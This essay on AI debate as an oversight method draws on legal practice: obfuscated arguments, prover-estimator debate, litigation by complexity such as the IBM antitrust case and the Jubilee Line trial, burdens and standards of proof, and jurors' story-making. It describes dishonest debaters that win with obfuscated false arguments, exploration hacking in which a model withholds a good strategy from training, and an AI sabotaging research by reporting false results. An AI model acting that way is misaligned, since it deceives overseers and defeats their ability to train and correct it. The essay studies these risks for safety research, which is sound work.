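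They expect stability to be common in science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. That is plausible for a manslaughter case in which several witnesses saw the car speeding. It is less plausible for a case in which the prosecutor has to trace a blurred number plate to a rental firm and then to a borrowed credit card, or for lawsuits that a litigant has deliberately complicated. Nobody has measured how many real questions have stable arguments.

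### Picking a claim at random

Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler procedure. Alice says which subclaims are true. If her argument is too sensitive to errors, Bob can show this, and she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

If Alice falsely says that most of the 90 studies favour the drug, and lists 60 that do, at least 15 of the 60 must be misdescribed. A random pick therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a misdescribed study. With three rounds of equally stable claims, a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 debates will catch her 99% of the time. If each claim had 90 parts, checking every branch would require checking 729,000 claims. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives its guarantee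 for each question separately, and an honest debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking people questions and recording the answers. Unstable arguments therefore limit every debate protocol theorists have studied so far. Barnes and Christiano had similarly concluded, from watching people argue about icebergs, that judges can trust a long argument only when checking steps at random would expose a flaw.

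### How much this settles

Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged in their 2025 post that they had not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. In a comment on the post, Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should substantially change views on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving replied in agreement.

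Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, asked Barnes to explain. If people had believed that obfuscation could make debate reward false answers, Pfau argued, a proof that it need not ought to change their minds. Barnes answered that the original problem had always been to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that means ignoring true ones too. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples.

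Barnes seems right about this, and the later proof by Li and colleagues strengthens the point. But unlike a rule of ignoring long arguments, the protocol lets developers see when training has failed, because Alice's average reward falls below a known level if the models can't find stable arguments they can back up. In the original game, a dishonest debater who had learned to obfuscate would have kept winning.

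Barnes also gave reasons to think the problem might be smaller than it looked in 2020. The recipe may not work for every false claim. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without being shown any translations. It might correctly identify a good translation but have no compact argument to offer a person who doesn't speak the language.

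### What experiments have found

Michael and colleagues saw little obfuscation in their New York University debates. The debates were brief and about short stories, so a dishonest debater would have found it hard to hide a mistake in a hundred steps of reasoning.

Irving thinks that experiments since 2020 have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem," and that researchers have neglected it because they didn't see it. This is a fair criticism, but it also means that the evidence for obfuscation still comes mainly from one team's physics debates. Barnes wanted future studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so researchers keep each one cheap and shallow.

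Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to use prover-estimator debate to train small versions of Meta's Llama, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same collection of reading questions as the New York experiment. Larger models decided whether the final claims were true. The training did not work, as the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the text.

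Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. Their experiment can't establish that, since models that can't split a claim sensibly would fail under any incentives. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts instead of giving it the reward the theory prescribes. They did not measure obfuscation, so the results don't show whether the protocol prevents it.

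They recommend building a set of deep arguments with hidden flaws, but only after training works in simpler cases. The set would also need equally long arguments without flaws. Otherwise a judge that had learned only to distrust long arguments would get a perfect score, just as jurors who doubt every expert will correctly reject the bad ones. Pfau suggested another kind of question, in which the judge decides whether a textbook used a particular theorem in a proof that only the debaters can see. A dishonest debater could present another valid proof, so the honest one would have to explain why a textbook author would be unlikely to choose it. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

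## Complexity as a litigation strategy

Barnes and Christiano's debaters could apparently defend a wrong answer to any of their physics questions by making the argument complicated enough. Critics have long accused trial lawyers of something similar, and some lawyers have boasted of it. In the late 1950s Bruce Bromley, a partner at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, told a seminar for federal judges that he could drag out the simplest antitrust case almost forever. Cravath later defended IBM in an antitrust case that lasted thirteen years. If lawyers can win this way even when judges have the power to stop them, AI debaters trained to win will probably learn to do it too.

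### Thirteen years against IBM

On January 17, 1969, the US Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the market for general-purpose business computers. The trial began on May 19, 1975, and the government dropped the case on January 8, 1982. By then more than 950 witnesses had testified, 87 in court and the rest in depositions (sworn interviews outside court), and the case had produced 30 million pages of documents, according to History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn*. Levy and Weizer's *System Error* puts the transcript at more than 104,000 pages. The judge had some material read aloud into the record with nobody on the bench, according to the guide to the trial archive at Hagley.

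Some of this complexity came from the subject. To prove a monopoly, the government had to define the computer market, and the industry kept changing during the case. The government also asked for a drastic remedy, breaking IBM into smaller companies. A narrower dispute could move faster. Telex, which made equipment that plugged into IBM's computers, won its own antitrust suit at trial in 1973, as Reason's *IBM* (1974) reports. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1975.

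Deliberate complication is harder to establish. The best candidate involves Control Data, an IBM rival that had also sued the company. According to *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, a history on a personal website, a court ordered IBM to give Control Data some 17 million pages in three months, and Control Data's lawyers spent four years building a computerised index to IBM's documents. When the two companies settled in January 1973, Control Data destroyed the index, so the Justice Department couldn't use it. The documents still existed, but searching them had become much more expensive. The companies may have had an ordinary reason for destroying the index, since it was lawyers' private work.

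IBM clearly benefited from the delay in one way, by staying in one piece. Its dominance had also eroded since 1969, according to a January 1982 news report, *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*, so there was less reason to break it up. But the same report also says that rulings in private suits against AT&T and Kodak had weakened the government's legal position, and that the official who dropped the case, after reviewing it for six months, called it "without merit." The case may have ended because IBM's dominance faded during the delay, or because IBM had been right all along. *AT&T and IBM*, a lawyer's comment from the time, points out that nobody can know exactly why a plaintiff drops a case. Computer buyers probably didn't benefit from the delay, if Levy and Weizer are right that the suit raised prices.

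### Twenty-one months on the Jubilee Line

The reasons a London fraud trial failed are much clearer, because HMCPSI, the inspectorate that oversees prosecutors in England and Wales, investigated it. According to its *Review of the Investigation and Criminal Proceedings Relating to the Jubilee Line* (2006), the trial began on 25 June 2003 and ended without a verdict on 22 March 2005, after costing the public more than £25 million.

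The case concerned contracts to extend an underground railway line. Prosecutors said two consultants had bribed London Underground staff for confidential financial reports. One charge concerned bids for the contracts. Another alleged that the consultants meant to use the reports to push up contractors' later claims for extra payments. A London Underground manager compared this to a builder who notices that a customer has set aside £5,000 for a job that should cost £3,500. The defendants denied this charge, and their lawyers pointed out that an engineer had to approve every claim on detailed evidence, so knowing the budget was of little use.

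The police had not investigated whether anyone had inflated a claim. They feared getting "bogged down" in the paperwork, according to HMCPSI's summary of the review. Prosecutors instead asked the jury to infer a dishonest purpose from the fact that the consultants had the reports, and would not say which reports the consultants had used. The defence lawyers therefore set out to show, report by report, that nobody had used them. They questioned the London Underground manager for 13 days and wanted to take him through about 60 files, asking the same question at the end of each. The jurors sent the judge a note about the lawyers: "don't they think they've made their point?" Prosecutors did not specify which reports they thought the consultants could have used until June 2004, eleven months after the evidence began.

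The subject itself was manageable. The evidence on the bids, which involved the same industry and some of the same witnesses, took only 27 days. The evidence on inflated claims ran from 30 September 2003 to 16 August 2004, and the weekdays in that period break down as follows:

| What happened | Days |
|---|---|
| The jury heard evidence | 90 |
| The evidence caused a delay, for example while a witness read documents | 33 |
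| The court did not sit for other reasons, such as jurors' illnesses and paternity leave | 80 |
| Holidays | 28 |

Almost half the time therefore went on things that had little to do with complexity. Then the first defendant to testify fell ill and gave only five days of evidence in five months. Prosecutors gave up because earlier appeal decisions required jurors to be able to remember the evidence for themselves, and some of it was by then 18 months old.

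HMCPSI found no deliberate time-wasting by the defence, although one prosecution lawyer complained of "a war of attrition". It thought the vague charge had left the defence little choice. Its view is fairly persuasive, since the defence dealt with the bids quickly and agreed most of the evidence on bribery. But the inspectors chose not to examine the defence's tactics in depth, and the judge, by convention, took no part in the review.

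Whatever the defence intended, the defendants benefited. The court acquitted them of every remaining charge, including the bribery charges, which the judge had thought strong enough to put to the jury. The lawyers were paid throughout, and defence costs came to about £22 million. The jurors fared worst. Seven of the eleven whom researchers later interviewed still had problems at work nearly five months after the trial.

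Intent matters when deciding whether to blame a lawyer, but it would make no difference in training an AI debater, because training reinforces whatever the model did before it won. If judges who get lost in an argument tend to side with the debater who complicated it, the model will learn to complicate arguments.

### What the jurors understood

Some commentators took the collapse as proof that juries can't cope with complicated fraud. English law bars researchers from asking jurors how they reached a verdict, but these jurors had never started deliberating, so the inspectors could interview them. *Report on Interviews with Jurors in the Jubilee Line Case* (Lloyd-Bostock, 2005) describes a day-long group discussion with eight jurors in August 2005, followed by individual interviews with eleven of the original twelve.

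The group remembered the charges, the main witnesses and much of the testimony, without their notes and more than four months after the trial. Four jurors had followed the evidence especially well and helped the others, while one or two had understood less. They complained mainly of boredom and found the questioning about the files extremely tedious. One said the volume of information was a burden, but that it was not difficult to understand. They did not know exactly what the prosecution had to prove on inflated claims, and had been waiting for the judge to explain it. HMCPSI blamed this on the prosecution's shifting case.

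Lloyd-Bostock warns that jurors who say they understood a case may not have. These jurors also had a reason to defend themselves, because the press had portrayed them as unable to remember the evidence. They never had to agree on a verdict, and nobody could check their conclusions against a correct one. Still, the interviews suggest that the court's procedures failed because of the trial's length before the case became too complex for the jurors.

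Two famous failures can't show how often complexity prevents a decision, because trials that end normally don't attract inquiries. HMCPSI thought the Jubilee Line case too unusual to settle the argument about juries. Complexity didn't protect AT&T, which agreed to break itself up to settle a government antitrust suit on the same day the government dropped its case against IBM. Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with A T & T* ranked both suits among the biggest, most complex and costliest the government had ever brought against companies.

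A broader sample is more reassuring. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod recruited 103 American judges and followed 75 civil and 85 criminal trials. They decided at random whether jurors could take notes and whether they could submit written questions to witnesses. Afterwards the judges and jurors filled in questionnaires. Three kinds of complexity emerged from the judges' answers: difficult evidence, difficult law and a large amount of information. None of these was significantly related to how often the judge agreed with the jury's verdict. Letting jurors ask questions was the most helpful measure when the evidence or the law was difficult.

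Other research on real trials supports this. In Kalven and Zeisel's earlier and larger study, *The American Jury*, judges and juries agreed almost as often in complex cases as in others, according to a review by the Federal Judicial Center. Zander's *Jury power* (2007) reports that English judges who had tried serious fraud cases wanted to keep juries for such cases.

But agreement between judge and jury doesn't show that they were right, since both can misunderstand the same evidence in the same way. Heuer and Penrod also could not assign complexity at random, and experiments that did have found that complexity sometimes matters. In one, jury-eligible adults watched a videotaped civil trial. Those who saw more plaintiffs took in less of the relevant evidence and blamed the defendant less, even though the evidence pointed the other way.

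Studies of trials also leave out disputes that settled before trial because they became too expensive for one side. Complicating a case probably has its greatest effect on these disputes, where it can lead to a settlement by raising costs, without confusing a judge or jury.

### Burying an opponent in documents

American civil courts require each side to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two ways lawyers abuse it. The side asking for documents can request far too many, which forces the other side to read them all and remove the irrelevant and confidential ones. The side handing them over can hide the important ones by producing far too many.

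Suppose a driver sues a car maker over faulty brakes, and the company delivers two million pages, one of which reports a failed test. If the driver's two lawyers each read a page a minute for eight hours each working day, they would need about eight years to finish. The company can prevail without fooling anyone by making it more expensive for the driver to continue than to accept a poor settlement.

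Discovery accounts for a third to a half of the cost of cases that use it, according to research Curl and colleagues cite. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchanged more than a thousand pages for each one shown at trial. The association has a stake in the issue, and some of those pages were probably worth checking. Some lawyers showed clearer bad faith by printing documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them nearly illegible and their readers nauseous.

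American courts have several responses:

- **Limits on discovery.** Requests must be proportionate to the needs of the case, and each side normally gets ten depositions and 25 written questions.
- **Narrower issues.** Judges can make the parties settle before trial what they actually dispute. In the AT&T case, Judge Harold Greene had both sides file successive written statements of what they intended to prove.
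- **Sanctions.** If a party defies a discovery order, the judge can make it pay costs, treat disputed facts as proven against it, or rule against it altogether.
- **Summary judgment.** A judge can decide a case without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. A party who says there is one must point to specific evidence.
- **Court-appointed experts.** In 1996, a judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four neutral scientists. They reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused the immune diseases in dispute.

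On the day the Jubilee Line case collapsed, England adopted guidance on narrowing long criminal trials. The guidance set a target of three months and told judges to press prosecutors about which charges were worth pursuing. Limits can also weaken as technology improves. Curl and colleagues point out that when software makes each document cheaper to review, judges may consider larger requests proportionate, so the total cost stays high.

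### When nobody knows where the flaw is

Tactics like these make it harder to find something that is in the record. The failed brake test is somewhere in the two million pages, the company's engineers may well know about it, and a lawyer with more time or better software could find it. AI debaters should handle this better than lawyers do, because they can search quickly and developers can fix the set of documents beforehand. An obfuscated argument is a different problem, because even the debater who made it doesn't know which step is false.

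Sanctions are of little use against an obfuscating debater, because they punish a party for withholding something and this debater has withheld nothing that would locate the mistake. Letting the opponent read the debater's internal computations might reveal that the debater doubts its own conclusion, but not where the argument goes wrong. Punishing complexity itself would penalise honest debaters too.

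Summary judgment could make things worse. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument cannot offer a specific objection, so a judge who demanded one would rule against the honest debater, even though that debater was right.

A neutral expert helps only if some expert can find the flaw. An expert may be able to do that for physics problems like those Barnes and Christiano used. But if the debaters are more capable than any person, the expert would have to be another AI system, which might not find the flaw either.

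Limits on length carry over better to AI debate. If an argument has ten steps instead of a thousand, the judge may be able to check them all. But a ten-step limit also excludes some true conclusions that need a longer defense. Prosecutors accept a similar loss when they drop a charge that may be true in order to keep a trial manageable.

Requiring a party to commit to a few decisive claims would also help in AI debate, but only partly. Early in the Jubilee Line trial, this would have meant naming the reports that mattered, and could have saved months. An AI debater could likewise be required to name three claims and lose if the judge finds any of them false, so that it couldn't switch to a new claim whenever its opponent refuted an old one. But the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example needs only two claims, that the number has no factor below X and none above it, and nobody can tell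 which is false. The judge must therefore be able to check the decisive claims.

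## Burdens and standards of proof as rules for judging debates

A judge who can't check the decisive claims still has to rule against one of the debaters, even if neither has found a flaw in the other's case. Courts often face this situation. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge may not refuse to decide a case because it is unclear. When the evidence is too weak to settle the case, rules on the burden of proof determine who loses.

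### Two burdens and three standards

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to avoid losing by default. A driver who sues a car maker over faulty brakes but offers no evidence of a fault will lose before a jury has anything to consider. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and whoever carries it loses if the jury has heard the evidence and is still not convinced.

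The standard of proof says how convinced the jury has to be. American courts use three, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives rough probabilities for them:

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | Above 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil cases, such as committing someone to a hospital against their will | 75–80% |
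| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | About 95% |

These figures come from scholars. Some courts refuse even to define reasonable doubt, and federal judges surveyed disagreed about the numbers, as Pardo and Allen (2008) note in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*. But the choice of standard can change a result. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, and the victims' relatives later won a civil suit over the same killings.

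### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

One way to choose a standard is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a judge thinks that a claim has probability *p* of being true. Accepting it would be a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*) × C(false acceptance). Rejecting it would be a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost of rejecting is *p* × C(false rejection). Accepting is the cheaper choice when

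*p* > C(false acceptance) / (C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in most civil cases. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold depends only on this ratio. The legal economist Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes alone don't justify a strict standard, because they make wrongful acquittals worse too.

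A 91% threshold for conviction doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Suppose juries are 95% sure of guilt in 100 cases and 80% sure in another 100, and these estimates are accurate. They convict in the first 100 cases, where five defendants are innocent, and acquit in the second 100, where 80 are guilty. That is 16 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If the juries had instead acquitted only in ten cases where they were 50% sure, five of those defendants would have been guilty, and the ratio would have been one to one.

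In AI debate, the judge can state a probability, as Michael and colleagues had their judges do, and leave developers to set the threshold. Developers could demand a higher probability for a program that controls a power station than for a film recommendation. But the stated probabilities have to be accurate. In debates, the New York judges' probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, except that the judges were overconfident when they felt very sure, which is the range a 91% threshold depends on.

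### Two elements at 70%

Most legal claims have several parts, called elements, and the plaintiff has to prove each one. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver and must prove that the driver ran a red light and that the cyclist's back injury dates from the crash. The jury thinks each is 70% likely. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, because the doubts compound as they did in the 100-step argument. The cyclist has proved every element, yet the claim as a whole is more likely false than true.

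The rule can also favour the weaker of two claims. In an example from Pardo and Allen, a plaintiff who proves both elements to 60% wins with a claim that is 36% likely. Another who proves one element to 90% and the other to 50% loses with a claim that is 45% likely. Courts could require the whole claim to exceed 50%, but then each element would have to be about 71% likely in a claim with two elements and 84% likely in a claim with four. The cyclist would need stronger proof of the injury whenever the law added an unrelated element.

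Pardo and Allen answer that jurors compare whole explanations instead of multiplying probabilities. Jurors ask which account of the crash best explains the evidence, given how simple and consistent it is, how much it covers, and how well it fits what they already believe. Then they check whether the winning account contains every element of the claim. Under the "clear and convincing evidence" standard, that account must be clearly more plausible than its rivals. In a criminal trial, jurors should acquit if any plausible account is consistent with innocence, even if guilt explains the evidence better.

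On this view, a plaintiff in a civil case can win with a story that is probably false. Pardo and Allen think that a plaintiff whose story is 40% likely should win against two defences that are each 10% likely. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, similarly treats the civil standard as a ratio of two probabilities. He argues that this removes the conjunction problem, the puzzle about multiplying the probabilities of a claim's separate elements.

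In *What is Relative Plausibility?*, Schwartz and Sober doubt that the problem is common or that comparing explanations solves it. The elements of a claim usually support one another. If one element is 70% likely, and the other is 90% likely if the first is true, the whole claim is 63% likely and the problem disappears. They also ask how plausibility differs from probability. If plausibility follows the same rules as probability, a story with two uncertain elements can't be more plausible than either element alone, and the problem returns.

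In most AI debate experiments, this dispute has no practical effect, because exactly one of the two answers is right, so the likelier one is always more than 50% likely. When debaters choose their own answers, both can be wrong. Rewarding an answer that is 40% likely over one that is 20% likely still makes sense in training, since it pushes the model towards better answers. But a developer who plans to act on the winning answer needs to know that it is probably false, so deciding whether to use an answer requires a probability threshold.

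### Failing to refute and failing to prove

Suppose Alice gives a long argument for a claim, and Bob says it is wrong but can't find the mistake. The judge could rule against Bob for failing to refute the claim, or against Alice for failing to prove it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes classic debate as putting the burden on Bob, since a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses.

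That rule works very well when the opponent knows where the flaws are. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a listener who must choose between two options. Each of five equally important facts favours one option or the other, and the listener wants the option that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five. Suppose Alice has to name three facts that favour her option, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of the three favours his. The listener will always choose correctly after seeing proof of at most one fact. If Alice's option is the wrong one, at most two facts favour it, so any three she names will include at least one that Bob can show favours his.

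The same rule fails with obfuscated arguments, where Bob knows that something on Alice's list is false but not what. Putting the burden on Alice protects the judge from these arguments, but also leads the judge to reject true claims that nobody can prove in the space available. Suppose 100 debates end in this kind of stalemate, and Alice is right in 30 of them. The judge accepts 70 false claims if the burden is on Bob, and rejects 30 true ones if it is on Alice. Putting the burden on Bob is better only if rejecting a true claim is more than 2.3 times as bad as accepting a false one.

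Judges in the New York experiment could use their comments between rounds to place burdens on the debaters. A cautious judge could announce that an answer would win only with positive proof, such as a calculation the judge can repeat from start to finish. Debate would then lose much of its power. A judge who demanded positive proof in the prime-counting game could no longer rely on Bob to pick the one number worth checking, and could accept only counts that Alice proved in full.

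Developers can also leave the question undecided. According to Buhl and colleagues, prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument isn't stable enough. That avoids false answers, but the protocol won't be very useful if it often returns none. During training, developers should still penalize at least one debater for a stalemate, because if they throw out undecided debates, a debater who expects to lose can avoid losing by making the argument impossible to follow.

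### When the same reply counts for less

A burden can also specify which reply is good enough. Glazer and Rubinstein's main result concerns a debate in which the listener hears only two facts, each of which must be true and help the side that cites it. In one example, two people argue about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day.

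If channel A's advocate cites one day and channel B's advocate answers with another, counting gives one point each and settles nothing. The listener does much better by announcing in advance which answers will count. Applied to the five weekdays, one of the best possible rules is:

| A's advocate cites | B's advocate wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
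| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The five reports can come out in 32 ways, and this rule picks the wrong channel in three of them. If just one advocate speaks and may cite two days, the best rule picks the wrong channel in four. If both advocates have to speak at the same time, the best rule makes the equivalent of five mistakes.

Under the rule in the table, neither Monday nor Wednesday is a good enough answer to the other. A's advocate can therefore open with either one and beat the other. A report that would win the debate for the first speaker can be worthless as an answer.

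This rule works even though every report carries equal weight, because the listener also learns from the reply about days that B's advocate did not cite. If B's advocate answers Monday with anything except Tuesday, the listener can infer that Tuesday's report favoured A as well. The disclosure models use the same inference from silence, but here the rule determines which omission is informative.

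People seem to have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report would be the better reply to Tuesday's. The two reports were equally informative, yet about 69% of the students chose Wednesday's. In a similar question about education in capital cities, 78% of another group chose good news from Brussels as the best reply to bad news from Amsterdam, over good news from Manila, Cairo or Mexico City.

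An AI debate judge that weighs each rebuttal by itself may be using the evidence badly. In debates about a story, for example, the judge could require a debater to answer a quotation with one from the same scene, and treat a quotation from elsewhere as a sign that the scene contains nothing helpful. It is unclear whether this would work, because passages in a story differ in importance and no one has listed them beforehand. People may also find the best rules too intricate. Glazer and Rubinstein think that real rules have to be simple to describe, and the best sequential rule they found for their capital cities example, using only the distinction between the Far East and elsewhere, makes seven mistakes, though an AI judge could follow a more complicated rule.

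### How a standard of proof changes behaviour

The cost formula takes the cases in front of the judge as given. Kaplow argues that a standard of proof should usually depend on how it affects people's behavior before any case begins. If courts demand less evidence, people considering harm face a greater risk of punishment, and this deters some of them. But people doing harmless things that look similar also face a greater risk, and some of them stop. Kaplow calls this effect chilling.

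Suppose that a slightly lower standard of proof raises the expected penalty for dumping waste in a river from 100 to 110. This deters the firms that would have gained between 100 and 110 from dumping. If each act of dumping does 300 worth of damage, society gains about 195 for each firm deterred. The lower standard also raises the expected penalty for harmless activity from 10 to 12, which stops activities worth about 11 each. If the change stops ten dumpers and 100 harmless firms, society gains 1,950 and loses 1,100, so the lower standard is better, and this result doesn't depend on whether the firm in court is more likely guilty than innocent.

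Kaplow treats some decisions differently, such as whether to license a drug. The regulator is deciding what to allow from now on, so the reasoning is much closer to the cost formula. AI debate involves both kinds of decision. A developer deciding whether to run a program that has won a debate is like the drug regulator. A developer who uses verdicts to train the debaters is setting penalties that will change how they behave later, which is the situation Kaplow's main argument addresses.

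An example with invented figures shows how much the standard of proof can affect a judge's accuracy. Suppose a model gives 90 honest answers and 10 false ones backed by obfuscated arguments. A lenient judge accepts 81 of the honest answers and all 10 false ones, so 81 of the 100 verdicts are right. A strict judge accepts 54 of the honest answers and rejects 8 of the false ones, so 62 verdicts are right.

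The lenient judge is more accurate but much worse for training. A false answer wins more often than an honest one with this judge, so the model will learn to give false answers until nearly every verdict is wrong. With the strict judge, an honest answer wins three times as often as a false one. Weak judges' tendency to accept wrong answers is therefore a more serious problem in training than one would expect from their overall accuracy.

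During training, a strict standard may also lead the model to stop giving true answers that it can't prove and offer safe but less useful ones instead. This is Kaplow's chilling effect. Because debate is zero-sum, each true answer that the judge wrongly rejects rewards the opponent for a baseless objection. If the standard is too strict, the models could learn to object to everything.

Ratios of right to wrong verdicts can also mislead when a standard succeeds in preventing wrongdoing. Kaplow observes that if the law deterred all wrongdoing and courts made only rare mistakes, every finding of liability would be a mistake, because no guilty people would be left. Likewise, if training made a model completely honest, every answer the judge rejected would be true, but that would be no reason to abandon the standard that had made the model honest.

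Kaplow admits that the data needed to set legal standards this way are not readily available. AI developers can get comparable data more easily by training copies of a model under different standards and comparing the results. The comparison is informative only if the models try the strategies that would earn the most reward. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a successful strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a model might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from seeing it. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method yet.

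### An acceptable rate of error

Buhl and colleagues also offer a way to decide how much error is tolerable. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument can hold even if some answers are wrong, but developers would have to show that debate training keeps the share of mistakes below some limit, that further training during use holds it there, and that mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

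The last condition depends mostly on the setting. In the sketch, the AI works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The possible damage before retraining is roughly the most damage one bad decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between retrainings. If one decision can waste at most $1,000 and developers retrain the model after every 500 decisions, the loss before retraining can't exceed $500,000.

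A criminal court can't treat mistakes this way, because an innocent prisoner gains nothing from the accuracy of other people's trials. The standard of proof therefore applies to each verdict separately. The safety case limits only the overall error rate, so a model that errs once in a hundred answers could concentrate its errors on the questions that matter most. This is tolerable when the damage from each decision is limited, but a low average rate would offer little reassurance about a single decision with catastrophic consequences. Even for the low-stakes setting, Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong version of the argument.

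### How to test a burden of proof

The main experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues did not compare different burdens of proof. Two other studies came closer. Parrish and colleagues in effect raised the standard of proof to 75% by changing their judges' pay, and Elasky and colleagues put more of the burden on the proposer by telling the judge to distrust the proposer's defence.

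Researchers could run a more direct test by giving judges the same transcripts with different instructions. Some judges would choose the more likely answer, some would accept the proposer's answer unless the critic refuted it, and some would accept it only if the proposer had proved it. The researchers could use questions with known answers, count false acceptances and false rejections separately, and apply the cost formula. This would be cheap, but the transcripts would come from debaters who had never debated under those rules. To answer Kaplow's question, researchers would have to train debaters under each rule and then count how often they still argued for something false.

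## Coherent stories, persuasive style and whether more judges help

A standard of proof sets how sure jurors must be, but not how they should reach that certainty. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors decide and concluded that they turn the evidence into a story rather than adding it up piece by piece. If people who judge AI debates do the same, a debater with a better story may beat one who is right.

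### From evidence to story

According to the story model in Pennington and Hastie's *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), jurors first arrange the evidence into a story of who did what and why. They learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions, then choose the one that best fits the story. If the story lacks something the crime requires, they should acquit.

Trials make this hard, because witnesses rarely describe events in the order they happened. In the manslaughter case, a doctor might testify about the victim's injuries before anyone has described the crash, and perhaps nobody saw the traffic signal change. Jurors fill such gaps with what they know about how people behave. A University of Alaska article describes how jurors in Pennington's research explained why a man accused of a stabbing had a knife. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume he had gone home to fetch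 it, which made the crime look planned. Working-class jurors found it easier to believe he always carried one, which left room for self-defence or an accident.

Pennington and Hastie had already found that jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories. In a memory test, people tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, even if nobody had presented them. But jurors might have chosen a verdict first and then invented a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore ran an experiment, published in full in 1988, to test whether stories cause verdicts.

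They played 130 students a recording of 100 sentences of evidence from a real murder trial, 50 for each side. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. Only the order of the sentences within each side's case varied. In story order, they followed the events as they had happened. In witness order, they followed the testimony at the original trial. The prosecution always went first. The table gives the share of students who chose murder:

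| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

With the same hundred sentences, the conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution told its story in order and 31% when only the defense did. When both sides used the same order, the advantage nearly disappeared. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, where two copies of one model should be equally good at telling stories.

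Students who heard both sides in story order were also more confident in their verdicts than the others, although everyone had the same evidence. A judge's confidence therefore depends partly on how well the advocates present their cases. The experiment can't show whether story order made the verdicts better or worse, because nobody had established the right verdict.

### When a good story is a true one

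According to Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, jurors believe a story when it explains the evidence from credible witnesses, has no missing parts, doesn't contradict itself and resembles other events they know about. They find it more convincing if no rival story meets these criteria equally well.

Some of these are good signs of truth. Real events can't contradict one another, and they leave traces that someone telling a false story has to explain away. Explaining them away gets harder as more facts are established, especially if an opponent can bring up the awkward ones.

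A short mystery called "The Diamond Necklace" illustrates this. A necklace disappears from a bed during a party. One guest, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Another, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels that leave deep marks in the carpet. Fiona took the necklace. Readers can easily imagine the colonel slipping it into a pocket, but that story doesn't explain the heel marks.

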